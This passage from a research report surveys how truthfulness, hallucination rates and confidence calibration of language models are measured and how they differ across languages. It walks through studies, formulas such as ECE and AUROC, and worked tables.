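All these methods look at the answers a model gives or prefers. A model also has to recognise when a user states a falsehood, and it may do this much worse in some languages. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made four false versions of each by changing the subject or the object, two at random and two plausibly. For example, "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" might become "Ottawa is the capital of Mozart" (random) or "Ottawa is the capital of Australia"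 (plausible). Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the statements in eight languages, 20,000 in total, and five models judged each one true or false.

Llama 3.1 8B accepted 85% of the true statements in German and 88% in Korean, so a test with only true statements would put Korean slightly ahead. But when statements were made false by swapping in a plausible new subject, it rejected 56% of them in German and only 29% in Korean. On a standard translated exam, its German score was only about 5 points higher than its Korean one.

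The rates at which a model accepts true statements and rejects false ones need to be read together, because a model can get a perfect score on either by always giving the same answer. A simple way to combine them is to subtract the percentage of false statements the model accepts from the percentage of true statements it accepts. The result is 0 for a model that can't tell true from false and 100 for a perfect one.

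| | German: true accepted (%) | German: false rejected (%) | German: combined | Korean: true accepted (%) | Korean: false rejected (%) | Korean: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.4 | 55.7 | 41 | 88.4 | 29.4 | 18 |
| Mistral Nemo | 74.2 | 69.8 | 44 | 76.0 | 52.2 | 28 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.4 | 88.7 | 42 | 27.4 | 94.2 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2 | 87.6 | 60 | 67.2 | 84.8 | 52 |

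*False statements here are those with a plausible new subject. The figures leave out "unsure" answers.*

Park and colleagues conclude that Llama and Mistral get worse at rejecting falsehoods in Korean and Japanese, while Qwen3 mostly leans towards answering "false". The combined figures show similar declines for Llama and Qwen3-14B, which are both about half as good at separating true from false in Korean as in German. But in Korean, Llama accepts too many statements and Qwen3 rejects too many. A question-answering test that scores only the chosen answer would miss this difference, which matters to a user who repeats a rumour and asks if it is right.

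The models also rejected plausible falsehoods at least as often as absurd ones in 59 of 80 comparisons. Park and colleagues suspect that models rely on how familiar a statement looks instead of checking the fact.

Gemini may have an advantage on sentences it wrote itself, and the researchers could check the wording only in English, Korean, French and Japanese. They also counted a changed statement as false if it wasn't in Wikidata, which is incomplete. That last problem affects every language equally, so it matters less when comparing them.

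### When answers ought to differ

A model's answers should not always agree across languages, because the correct answer to some questions depends on the country. *XLQA* (2025) criticises earlier tests for assuming that a correct answer stays correct in every language, and labels 3,000 questions by whether this is true. To find questions where it might not be, the researchers had a language model answer each question from evidence in each language, then looked for answers that differed in meaning from the English one.

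A question that names a country should get the same answer in every language. When a question leaves the country out, a tester can find out which one the model assumes. *Location Not Found* (2026) does this with 2,156 questions and answers, such as who the first president was, and allows for countries that have never had one. *MAPLE* (2026) also leaves the country out of questions such as "Which football league is the top flight?", but supplies it separately. It pairs that country with a second one that has a different right answer, to test whether the model changes its answer when the country changes.

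Questions of value have no reference answer. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) uses 142 parallel value questions in eight languages, hand-picked from the European Values Study, a large international survey. It leaves out factual questions, such as those about age or occupation. The questions keep the survey's own human translations, which reduces the risk that a model is reacting to a translation error.

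The harder task was to separate the effect of language from the effect of trivial changes to the prompt. For each of 24 questions, the researchers tried all 120 orders of the five answer options, two kinds of label, three ways of ending the prompt and eight languages, 5,760 versions in all. They then calculated the mutual information between response R and language L:

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

H(R) is the uncertainty about the response, in bits, and H(R | L) is the uncertainty that remains once the language is known. If a model's answers vary only because of the order of the options, knowing the language hardly reduces this uncertainty, and I(R; L) is close to zero.

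Labat and colleagues started with more than thirty open models and kept the seven most consistent, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. After adjusting for the number of possible values, they found that responses depended more on language than on any of the other changes in all seven models. The effect was strongest for whether people need a job to develop their talents (0.56 bits on average, out of a possible 1.58). Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's most frequent answer was to agree in three languages, disagree in one and stay neutral in four. All seven models disagreed in every language with favouring men over women for jobs. Labat and colleagues suggest that post-training against harmful statements may have produced this unanimity, but they didn't test this.

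Choosing questions by hand doesn't remove every doubtful case. The survey also includes a question about whether people who don't work turn lazy, which is partly a claim about how people behave. Testers can check each question by asking what evidence would settle it. If evidence could settle it for everyone, conflicting answers count against the model's truthfulness. If the correct answer depends on the country, testers should score the model's answer against that country's facts. If no evidence could settle it, a difference between languages is worth reporting but isn't a factual error. Averaging that difference into a consistency score would make the model look less truthful than it is.

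## Measuring hallucination in long answers

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. A question about a capital city has one answer to check, but a biography of several paragraphs may contain 80 statements, and a model may get most of them right and hallucinate the rest. Researchers count hallucinations either by splitting the answer into single claims and checking each one, or by training a detector to mark the false words. Both methods rely on tools and reference texts that are usually better in English.

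### Checking claims one by one

The usual way of checking claims comes from *FActScore* (2023). A language model breaks the answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A model then compares each statement with passages from a reference text, usually Wikipedia. The score of an answer y is

f(y) = (1/|A<sub>y</sub>|) Σ<sub>a</sub> S(a, C)

where A<sub>y</sub> is the set of claims in the answer, C is the reference text, and S(a, C) is 1 if the text supports claim a and 0 if it doesn't. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won three Nobel Prizes" contains two claims, of which one is right (she won two), so it scores 50%. A model's FActScore is its average over all the questions it answered.

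FActScore gives every claim equal weight, as *OpenFActScore* (2025) points out. A model therefore gets the same credit for saying that someone attended a renowned university as for saying that they attended MIT, an example from *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024). FActScore also favours short answers, because it measures precision but not recall.

A true claim that is missing from the reference counts as unsupported, which puts languages with less detailed Wikipedia articles at a disadvantage. Shafayat and colleagues picked 100 people with especially long articles in each of eight languages and translated the articles into English. The Swahili articles averaged 866 words, while English Wikipedia's articles on the same people averaged 5,003. The shorter the reference, the more the score differed from human judgement.

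The other steps can also be less reliable outside English. For *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), native speakers checked biographies that GPT-4 and Gemini Pro had written in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. When GPT-3.5 split the text into claims, it made 0.25 errors per sentence in Spanish and 0.58 in Bengali. In a separate test on translated text, a multilingual search tool found the most relevant passage 86% of the time in English and 52% in Bengali. When a Mistral model judged the claims, its scores were close to the human scores in Spanish and Arabic, but it was much too strict in Bengali.

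Some of this is fixable. An open Gemma model fine-tuned to split text made only 0.22 errors per Bengali sentence. English Wikipedia was a better reference than Bengali Wikipedia even for facts about Bengali people, but Spanish Wikipedia was better than English Wikipedia for facts about people well known locally. Translating everything into English therefore helps some languages more than others.

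Leaving some answers unscored can hide a gap between languages. Vu and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-4 for 100 biographies in each language and scored only the relevant ones.

| GPT-4, 100 biographies per language | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 72 | 63 | 68 |
| Irrelevant | 1 | 8 | 29 |
| Declined to answer | 27 | 29 | 3 |
| Claims per relevant biography | 81 | 62 | 46 |
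| Claims supported (%) | 82.9 | 74.3 | 72.0 |

Spanish scores 11 points higher than Bengali. Counting the irrelevant biographies as zero would make the scores about 82% and 50%, and the gap 31 points. That is a harsh way to count them, and the lists of people differed between languages, but a Bengali user would still have received those 29 biographies.

### Marking false words with a detector

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, trained a hallucination detector for 30 languages. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to read a Wikipedia text followed by a model's answer and label each token of the answer as hallucinated or not. The training data were about 30,000 English passages with inserted errors, which they machine-translated into the 30 languages.

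Detectors miss some errors and flag some correct words, so the researchers adjust the count:

rate = (P × H) / (R × N) × 100%

The estimated share of false tokens is P × H / (R × N), where H is the number of tokens the detector flags and N is the total number of tokens. Precision P is the share of flagged tokens that are really false, and recall R is the share of false tokens that the detector flags. Suppose the detector flags 100 of 2,000 tokens, with 80% precision and 50% recall. Then 80 of the flagged tokens are false, and they are half of all the false tokens, so the estimate is 160 false tokens, or 8% of the total.

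The adjustment depends on accurate estimates of P and R. People labelled errors in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. For the other languages, the researchers used errors that GPT-4 had inserted and labelled itself. In the five languages with both kinds of label, the two sets of estimated rates correlated strongly (0.83). But replacing GPT-4's labels with human ones still lowers both P/R and the estimated rate by about a quarter in German, and raises them by about a tenth in Arabic.

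Hebrew had the highest estimated rate, 16.8%, and Sindhi the lowest, 5.8%. The detector's recall on GPT-4's errors was 33% in Hebrew and 69% in Sindhi, so the formula multiplies the Hebrew count by 2.5 and the Sindhi count by 1.2. Without this adjustment, roughly 6.7% of tokens are flagged in Hebrew and 4.9% in Sindhi, so most of the gap between the two languages comes from the adjustment. The adjustment may be right, but if GPT-4 labelled its Hebrew errors badly, the Hebrew rate is far too high.

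Other detectors also do worse outside English. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M^3*, tested open and commercial models as detectors in English, Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, and found them most accurate in English and least accurate in Hindi. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) also reports lower scores in Bangla and Amharic than in English for detectors that read a model's hidden states.

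### Errors per answer and errors per token

Models tend to write longer answers in high-resource languages, and a longer answer has more room for mistakes. In this invented example, the choice of unit reverses the ranking:

| | English | Khmer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 400 | 100 |
| False tokens per answer | 24 | 10 |
| False tokens per 100 tokens | 6 | 10 |

Hallucination looks worse in English when measured per answer, but worse in Khmer when measured per token. Both measures are useful because the first shows how much false text someone meets when reading a whole answer, and the second shows how unreliable any given phrase is.

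Tokens also cover different amounts of text in different languages. Thoresen and Smart (2026) warn in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* that models split low-resource languages into smaller tokens, which may inflate the rate per token. If the model split every Khmer word into three times as many tokens, the same answer would have 300 tokens, 30 of them false. The rate would still be 10%, but Khmer would now look worse than English in false tokens per answer as well. The rate rises only if false words are split into more tokens than true ones, as invented names might be. Counting claims avoids the problem, provided the model that splits answers into claims works equally well in both languages.

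The share of answers with at least one flagged token is even more sensitive to length. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of correct tokens at random, it will flag about 10% of entirely correct answers with 10 tokens and 26% of those with 30.

### Three studies that seem to disagree

*Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) applied FActScore to biographies of the same 485 people in 19 languages. It tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3, Aya 23 and Qwen2 families. The table gives averages over all six models, for prompts in the same language as the answer. The last column is approximate because it multiplies the average number of claims by the unsupported share.

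| Languages | Supported by English Wikipedia (%) | Supported by own-language Wikipedia (%) | Claims per answer | Unsupported by English Wikipedia, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8 | 70.3 | 82 | 23 |
| High-resource (5) | 69.3 | 58.5 | 73 | 22 |
| Medium-resource (8) | 61.3 | 47.8 | 59 | 23 |
| Low-resource (5) | 47.6 | 44.4 | 34 | 18 |

*The claims per answer are those from the comparison with English Wikipedia.*

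The share of unsupported claims rises as language resources fall, mainly because the number of supported claims drops from about 59 in English to 16 in the low-resource languages. The number of unsupported claims hardly changes until the low-resource group, where it is smaller.

The gap between English and the other high-resource languages depends heavily on the reference text. The other languages trail English by 2.5 points when Mistral 7B judges the claims against English Wikipedia, and by almost 12 when it judges them against each language's own Wikipedia. The reference may not be the only cause, because Mistral 7B also had to work in those languages in the second comparison. The two comparisons should be identical for English, so the 1.5-point difference between them gives some idea of the noise. The researchers also lowered the scores of answers with few claims, which counts against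 languages with short answers.

Prompting in English for an answer in a low-resource language raised the supported share from 47.6% to 56.9%. This could mean that the models had learned more than they produced when prompted in that language. But the two figures cover different sets of answers, because the researchers discarded answers in the wrong language and English prompts produced more of those.

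Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used their detector on 11 open instruct models of roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Aya 23, EuroLLM, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. GPT-4 wrote about 51,000 questions from articles in each language's own Wikipedia. The models produced more false tokens in high-resource languages because their answers were longer. But the share of tokens that were false did not correlate with the amount of text in a language, measured by either its share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia.

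Hallucination rates were also higher in model families that officially support more languages (a correlation of 0.88). This is weak evidence that adding languages makes a model less truthful, because it comes from only six families that also differ in many other ways.

Thoresen and Smart found a clear gap between languages in 2026. They gave five open models a Wikipedia text and a question whose answer appears word for word in the text, then used a small trained classifier to mark tokens in the models' answers that the text didn't support.

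| Answers with at least one flagged token (%) | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7 | 17 | 52 | 60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 4 | 12 | 26 |
| Cogito 32B | 1 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Cogito 70B | 3 | 6 | 8 | 19 |

The rates per token follow the same pattern, rising for Qwen3-0.6B from 3% in English to 36% in Icelandic. The researchers caution that the classifier may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages. In tests on Danish and German, it mislabelled about 10% of tokens, which is higher than the rates per token it measured for the four larger models in those languages. However, the tests included deliberately falsified answers and may have been harder.

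Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Thoresen and Smart tested whether a model sticks to a text it is given. A model that reads Icelandic poorly will fail this test regardless of what it knows, so their result doesn't contradict a study of what models recall from training. The answers they tested may also have been short. In Icelandic, the classifier flagged 18% of Cogito 32B's tokens and 18% of its answers, as one would expect if it mostly accepted or rejected whole answers.

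Answer length doesn't explain why the other two studies disagree, because both adjust for it. Chataigner and colleagues report false content as a share of claims, and Obaid ul Islam and colleagues report it as a share of tokens. The two studies do agree that low-resource languages get less false content per answer.

The choice of languages partly explains this. The 30-language study omits English, and it also omits the least-resourced languages, such as Amharic, Hausa and Tamil, because GPT-4 wrote too poorly in them to produce test data. Only Malay, of the biography study's five low-resource languages, is also in the 30-language study, and few of the Malay biographies were actually in Malay.

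The questions also differed. The biography study used the same people, many of them American, for every language. In the 30-language study, Sindhi questions came from Sindhi articles and Hebrew questions from Hebrew articles, so one set may have been easier than the other.

It is unclear why the biography study found a drop of 8 points between high- and medium-resource languages, most of which the 30-language study also covers. The models may really recall fewer facts about the same people in Turkish than in French, and differences in question difficulty would obscure this. Errors in the detector's adjustment could also obscure a real link with resources. To find out, researchers would need to run both methods on the same answers to parallel questions, with human labels in every language.

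### Results for widely used assistants

In 2024, Shafayat and colleagues asked commercial models for biographies of the people who led each country in 2015. They translated the answers into English and checked them against English Wikipedia.

| Claims supported (%) | English | Spanish | Chinese | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57 | 57 | 40 | 12 | 59 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70 | 70 | 43 | 36 | 62 |
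| GPT-4 Turbo | 62 | 63 | 49 | 58 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 59 | 53 | 58 | 65 |

The Bengali score rose from 12% with GPT-3.5 to 58% with GPT-4 Turbo, almost level with English. But GPT-4 Turbo's Bengali answers were shorter and contained fewer facts than its English ones, so they weren't necessarily as useful. All four models scored lower in Chinese, a high-resource language, than in Swahili. These models are now old, and the results are weak evidence of how their successors would perform.

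*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a larger and more recent study of answers about news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran it with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers and significant accuracy problems in 20%. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), largely because of Gemini.

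In its press release (2025), the EBU calls the failings "systemic, cross-border, and multilingual". This fairly describes where problems occurred, but they weren't necessarily equally common everywhere. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems ranged from 8% to 40% between broadcasters. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers, which would give a margin of error of around 7 points at an average rate of 20%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the range. However, some journalists may have been stricter than others, and each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting, which may have been easier to find online in some countries than in others. The EBU says the study wasn't designed to compare languages.

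Assistants gave at least one source link more often in English than across all the languages combined, so a user who asks in another language is less likely to get a link for checking the answer. Unlike the other comparisons, this one doesn't depend on the journalists' judgement.

The report also shows ChatGPT saying in French, for Radio-Canada, that Donald Trump's trade war mainly targeted Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity said in Dutch, for a Belgian broadcaster, that it mainly targeted the European Union. The assistant, the country and the requested sources all changed along with the language, so the example can't show which of them caused the answers to differ.

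Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cited the 2025 results. By then, 10% of respondents to an international survey were using chatbots for news. The EBU has asked developers to publish their own results regularly, by language and market.

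## Checking whether confidence means the same in each language

A hallucination does less harm when people can see that the model was unsure. Many programs act on a model's answer only if its confidence is above some threshold, and otherwise pass the question to a person. One threshold can work for every language only if the same confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in each. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

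### Where the confidence comes from

A tester can read confidence from the probabilities the model computes, ask the model for a number, or look at how it words its answer.

On a multiple-choice question, the confidence is the probability of the chosen option. A free-text answer has many tokens, and multiplying their probabilities would make every long answer look doubtful. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MLINGCONF*, take the geometric mean instead:

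confidence = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>

where p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub> are the probabilities of the answer's n tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its confidence is 0.6. The mean also depends on how a model splits words. A language with more tokens per word has more word endings that are easy to predict, which may push the mean up without making the answer any more likely to be true.

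A variant called P(True) avoids some of these problems. The tester shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". The tester can also ask the model to give its confidence as a number, such as a percentage, which works even with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. A model's wording can express confidence too, through phrases such as "I think" or "It's definitely".

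The same model can appear much more overconfident by one measure than by another. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, in 27% when it could decline to answer, and in 80% when it had to choose a number.

The language of the instruction also affects measured confidence. Yeom and colleagues kept each question and answer fixed and changed only the language of the instruction asking whether the answer was true. This changed the average calibration error of their ten models by up to 4 percentage points. The error was lowest with French instructions and highest with Korean or Chinese ones. One correct French answer received a confidence of 1.00 under English or French instructions and less than 0.001 under Chinese or Hindi ones. The words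 "True" and "False" stayed in English throughout, which may have contributed to these differences. A tester who translates the instruction along with the question therefore changes two things that can affect confidence.

### Calibration error and AUROC

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually 10 or 15 of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

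ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/N) × |conf<sub>b</sub> − acc<sub>b</sub>|

Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and conf<sub>b</sub> and acc<sub>b</sub> are the bin's average confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in Khmer. On 60 of them, its confidence averages 90% and it gets 54 right, which is also 90%, so this bin adds nothing to the ECE. On the other 40, its confidence averages 60% but it gets 16 right, or 40%. This bin has a gap of 20 percentage points and contains 40% of the answers, so the ECE is 0.4 × 20% = 8%.

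ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from eight families on MMMLU, the translated exam questions. Llama 3's ECE was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages, where the model was generally underconfident. Aya, a multilingual family, was overconfident in all the languages tested, with an ECE of 20.7% in English and 26.8% elsewhere. Reporting average confidence minus accuracy alongside the ECE shows this difference.

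A model can also have a low ECE without its confidence being useful. After English, Llama 3's lowest ECE was in Yoruba, at 8.2%, but it answered only 27.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that does little better than guessing and gives every option a probability near 25% is well calibrated, but users can't rely on its confidence to decide which answers to trust.

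AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama 3 scored 0.80 in English and 0.58 in Yoruba.

AUROC and ECE can diverge, and problems with each need different fixes. In 2024, Xue and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's average AUROC stayed between 0.68 and 0.71 in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai, while its ECE ranged from 23% in English to 41% in Thai. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well in each language, but was further from its actual accuracy in Thai than in English. Rescaling the confidence scores may fix that. However, Zhou and colleagues found a lower AUROC outside English in all eight families, and rescaling does little to raise AUROC.

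The size of the gap also depends on the kind of confidence. Zhou and colleagues compared several kinds on short factual questions and maths problems that Llama 3 answered in its own words.

| Llama 3, ECE (%) | Facts, English | Facts, other languages | Maths, English | Maths, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (geometric mean) | 13.5 | 33.9 | 18.9 | 42.9 |
| P(True) | 19.2 | 31.7 | 11.0 | 12.6 |
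| Stated number | 26.9 | 41.1 | 12.8 | 23.8 |

In maths, the other languages trail English by 24 points when confidence is measured with token probabilities, but by less than 2 when it is measured with P(True). A finding that a model is badly calibrated in some language therefore means little unless we know which measure of confidence was used.

### What happens to a threshold set in English

Du and colleagues measured how a confidence threshold set in English affects users of other languages. They tested 25 models that return probabilities for a set of options rather than chat replies. A program acts directly on those probabilities, for example to route a request or block a harmful one. They compared 1,880 English items with 23,746 matching items in 13 other languages, on tasks ranging from exam knowledge to toxicity.

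On average, accuracy was 3.5 points lower outside English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. In English, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.4 points. Overconfidence grew in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language.

For each model, the researchers then found the lowest threshold at which accepted answers were 95% accurate in English and applied it unchanged to the other languages.

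| | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy at the English threshold (%) | Share accepted at a 95% threshold of its own (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6 | 61.5 |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8 | 66.7 |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4 | 72.2 |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1 | 72.0 |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6 | 79.9 |
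| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6 | 73.4 |

Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions in English and the same 1,000 in Tamil, and a person handles every question below the threshold.

| | Accepted | Wrong among those accepted | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 850 | about 43 | 150 |
| Tamil, English threshold | 800 | 80 | 200 |
| Tamil, higher threshold | 600 | 30 | 400 |

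With the English threshold, the service accepts fewer answers in Tamil than in English, yet Tamil users get nearly twice as many wrong answers. Raising the threshold restores 95% accuracy but rejects another 200 answers, of which 50 were wrong and 150 were right.

Part of that loss is unavoidable because the models answer fewer Tamil questions correctly. The rest occurs because their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil. AUROC fell from 0.895 on the English versions to 0.853 on the Tamil ones. A new threshold could correct for confidence that was only too high by a fixed amount, but more right Tamil answers are mixed in with the wrong ones just above the old threshold, so raising it removes both.

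These averages combine very different results across tasks and models. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3, whereas on reasoning both fell by 1.4. In Tamil, the eight models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. The Tamil figure of 90.0% averages both groups, so it is a poor guide to how any one model will do.

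The true gap may be somewhat larger than reported, because about a fifth of the items were translated by language models, and such translations are easier for these models. On human translations alone, accuracy fell by 4.1 points and confidence by 2.2. These results do not test whether chat assistants behave the same way, because a probability over fixed options is simpler than confidence in a free-text answer.

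A shared confidence threshold also affects how often questions in each language are sent to a larger model. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a small model passes its least confident questions to a larger one. They used models of 1 to 4 billion parameters in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. When they ranked all the questions together by confidence, the share passed on differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. Setting the same quota for every language removed this difference with little loss of overall accuracy. But on difficult knowledge questions, confidence hardly predicted which errors the larger model would correct, so passing on an equal share from each language brought little benefit.

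### Correcting the scale

The simplest remedy is to set a separate confidence threshold for each language, which requires questions with known answers in that language. Du and colleagues aimed for 95% accuracy and reached 93.7% on average with 50 labelled questions per language, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500.

Temperature scaling corrects the probabilities themselves:

p′<sub>i</sub> = p<sub>i</sub><sup>1/T</sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub><sup>1/T</sup>

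Here p<sub>i</sub> is the model's probability for option i, the sum runs over all the options, and T is the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities together. With T = 2, for example, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. Changing T doesn't change which option the model chooses. The tester picks the T that makes confidence best match accuracy on labelled items.

Choosing a temperature for each language using 500 labelled items cut the average ECE outside English from 4.1% to 2.9%. Using 50 items brought no improvement. Reusing the English temperature overcorrected, turning 2.7 points of overconfidence into 2.1 points of underconfidence. For the two models built on Qwen3.5, no single temperature worked, and the ECE rose from 4.8% to 8.9% even with 500 items in the right language. A developer should therefore check the result on items not used to choose the temperature.

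### Reading confidence from earlier layers

Temperature scaling adjusts the model's final probabilities. Zhou and colleagues looked for better probabilities in earlier layers. They converted the hidden state at each layer into probabilities, the technique that revealed "Ottawa" inside Llama 2, and measured how probable each layer made the model's final answer. In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3, and then got worse. The researchers suspect that English-centred training reshapes the last layers. This would fit their data, but they didn't test it directly.

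The researchers' method, LACE, uses labelled questions to find the layers in each language that are better calibrated than the final layer, then averages the probabilities from those layers. They combined it with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to observed accuracy.

| MMMLU, average over languages | Llama 3, ECE (%) | Llama 3, AUROC | Aya, ECE (%) | Aya, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
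| Last layer | 22.4 | 0.64 | 24.4 | 0.68 |
| Last layer, one temperature for all languages | 23.4 | 0.64 | 15.4 | 0.68 |
| LACE | 6.0 | 0.73 | 11.4 | 0.68 |
| LACE with isotonic regression | 3.1 | 0.69 | 3.5 | 0.67 |

A single temperature didn't help Llama 3, and it left AUROC unchanged in both models. LACE raised Llama 3's AUROC, so the model's earlier layers distinguished right from wrong answers better than its last layer did. LACE with isotonic regression cut the ECE from 23.5% to 2.8% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

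The comparison slightly favors LACE, because it used a separate correction for each language while the last layer used one correction for all of them. The benefit was smaller for free-text answers. On short factual questions, LACE lowered Llama 3's average ECE only from 24.4% to 20.8%, and in English it raised the ECE from 15.5% to 18.2%. LACE also needs access to hidden states, so only the developers of most commercial models can use it on them.

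### Training a confidence estimator in one language

Labelled questions are scarce in many languages, so an estimator that works without them would be valuable. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained one on French alone and applied it to five other languages. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's hidden states:

confidence = σ(v · h + b)

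Here h is a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The probe learns v, b and the weights in the average. It learned from answers that GPT-4.1 had marked right or wrong. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B on short factual questions, with the probe applied to the last token of each answer.

| | French | Spanish | Russian | Polish | English | Japanese |
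|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, probe trained in French | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, probe trained in the tested language | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ECE, probe trained in French (%) | 12 | 20 | 16 | 24 | 22 | 16 |

In Spanish and Russian, the French probe separated right from wrong answers about as well as a probe trained in the language itself, but in Japanese it did much worse. Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that AUROC falls roughly with linguistic distance from French, though the low English score doesn't fit this pattern well. Calibration depended more on whether the model was about as accurate in the new language as in French. That makes sense, because a probe that has learned how often the model is right in French will give confidence scores that reflect that rate in other languages too. On a second set of questions, AUROC was at least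 0.72 in every language, but ECE reached 42% in Russian.

Plain token probabilities ranked Spanish answers (0.81) nearly as well as the probe did, and Japanese answers far better (0.81 against 0.64). But they were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 61% in Spanish. A developer without labelled data might do best to use the probe for related languages and token probabilities for distant ones, and to trust only the ranking in either case.

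When Kyriakou and colleagues removed layers from the probe's input, the middle layers mattered most, which supports the shared-space view. At least part of the signal that separates right answers from wrong ones is similar across several languages. The model's stated confidence reflected this signal poorly. When Qwen3 8B gave its confidence as a number, the ECE was 59% in Spanish and 72% in Japanese. Under this report's definition of honesty, that is a failure of honesty as well as calibration, provided the probe detects something the model itself represents as doubt. The tests covered two models of 8 billion parameters and six high-resource languages, and they expect weaker transfer to low-resource languages.

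### Confidence that post-training adds

Some overconfidence may come from post-training. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, fine-tuned three small open models on instructions in high-resource languages and tested them in up to 42 languages. The models also grew more confident, but not more accurate, in Yoruba, which was absent from the training data. Fine-tuning on one dataset raised Gemma 2 2B's average expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.1% to 31.7%.

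This matters for honesty training because the confident manner carried over to other languages more easily than the ability to justify it. Label smoothing reduced the problem and kept Gemma's ECE at 4.4%. It trains the model to assign slightly less than 100% probability to each correct token and spread the rest over the alternatives. But in their own fine-tuning runs, Du and colleagues found that label smoothing widened the calibration gap between English and other languages. Both results can hold, because a method can lower the error in every language but lower it most in English.

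### Confidence in words

Most users see a model's confidence only in phrases such as "I think", never as a probability. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how models use such phrases and how people react to them. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 parallel exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They put ten sample answers in the prompt, five confident and five hedged, so that the models would include such phrases. Speakers of each language then rated the strength of GPT-4o's phrases.

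GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers and about 4% of its English ones. It used strong wording in 42% of English answers, 53% of German ones and 80% of Mandarin ones. Linguists have found similar differences between human speakers, so a hedge in Japanese may reflect convention more than uncertainty.

Confident wording was a somewhat useful sign of accuracy in GPT-4o and almost no use in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In English, 11% of the answers GPT-4o worded confidently were wrong, compared with 19% of all its answers. The figures were 15% and 23% in Japanese, and 18% and 24% in Mandarin. Llama was wrong in 70% of its confident Japanese answers, about the same as in all its Japanese answers.

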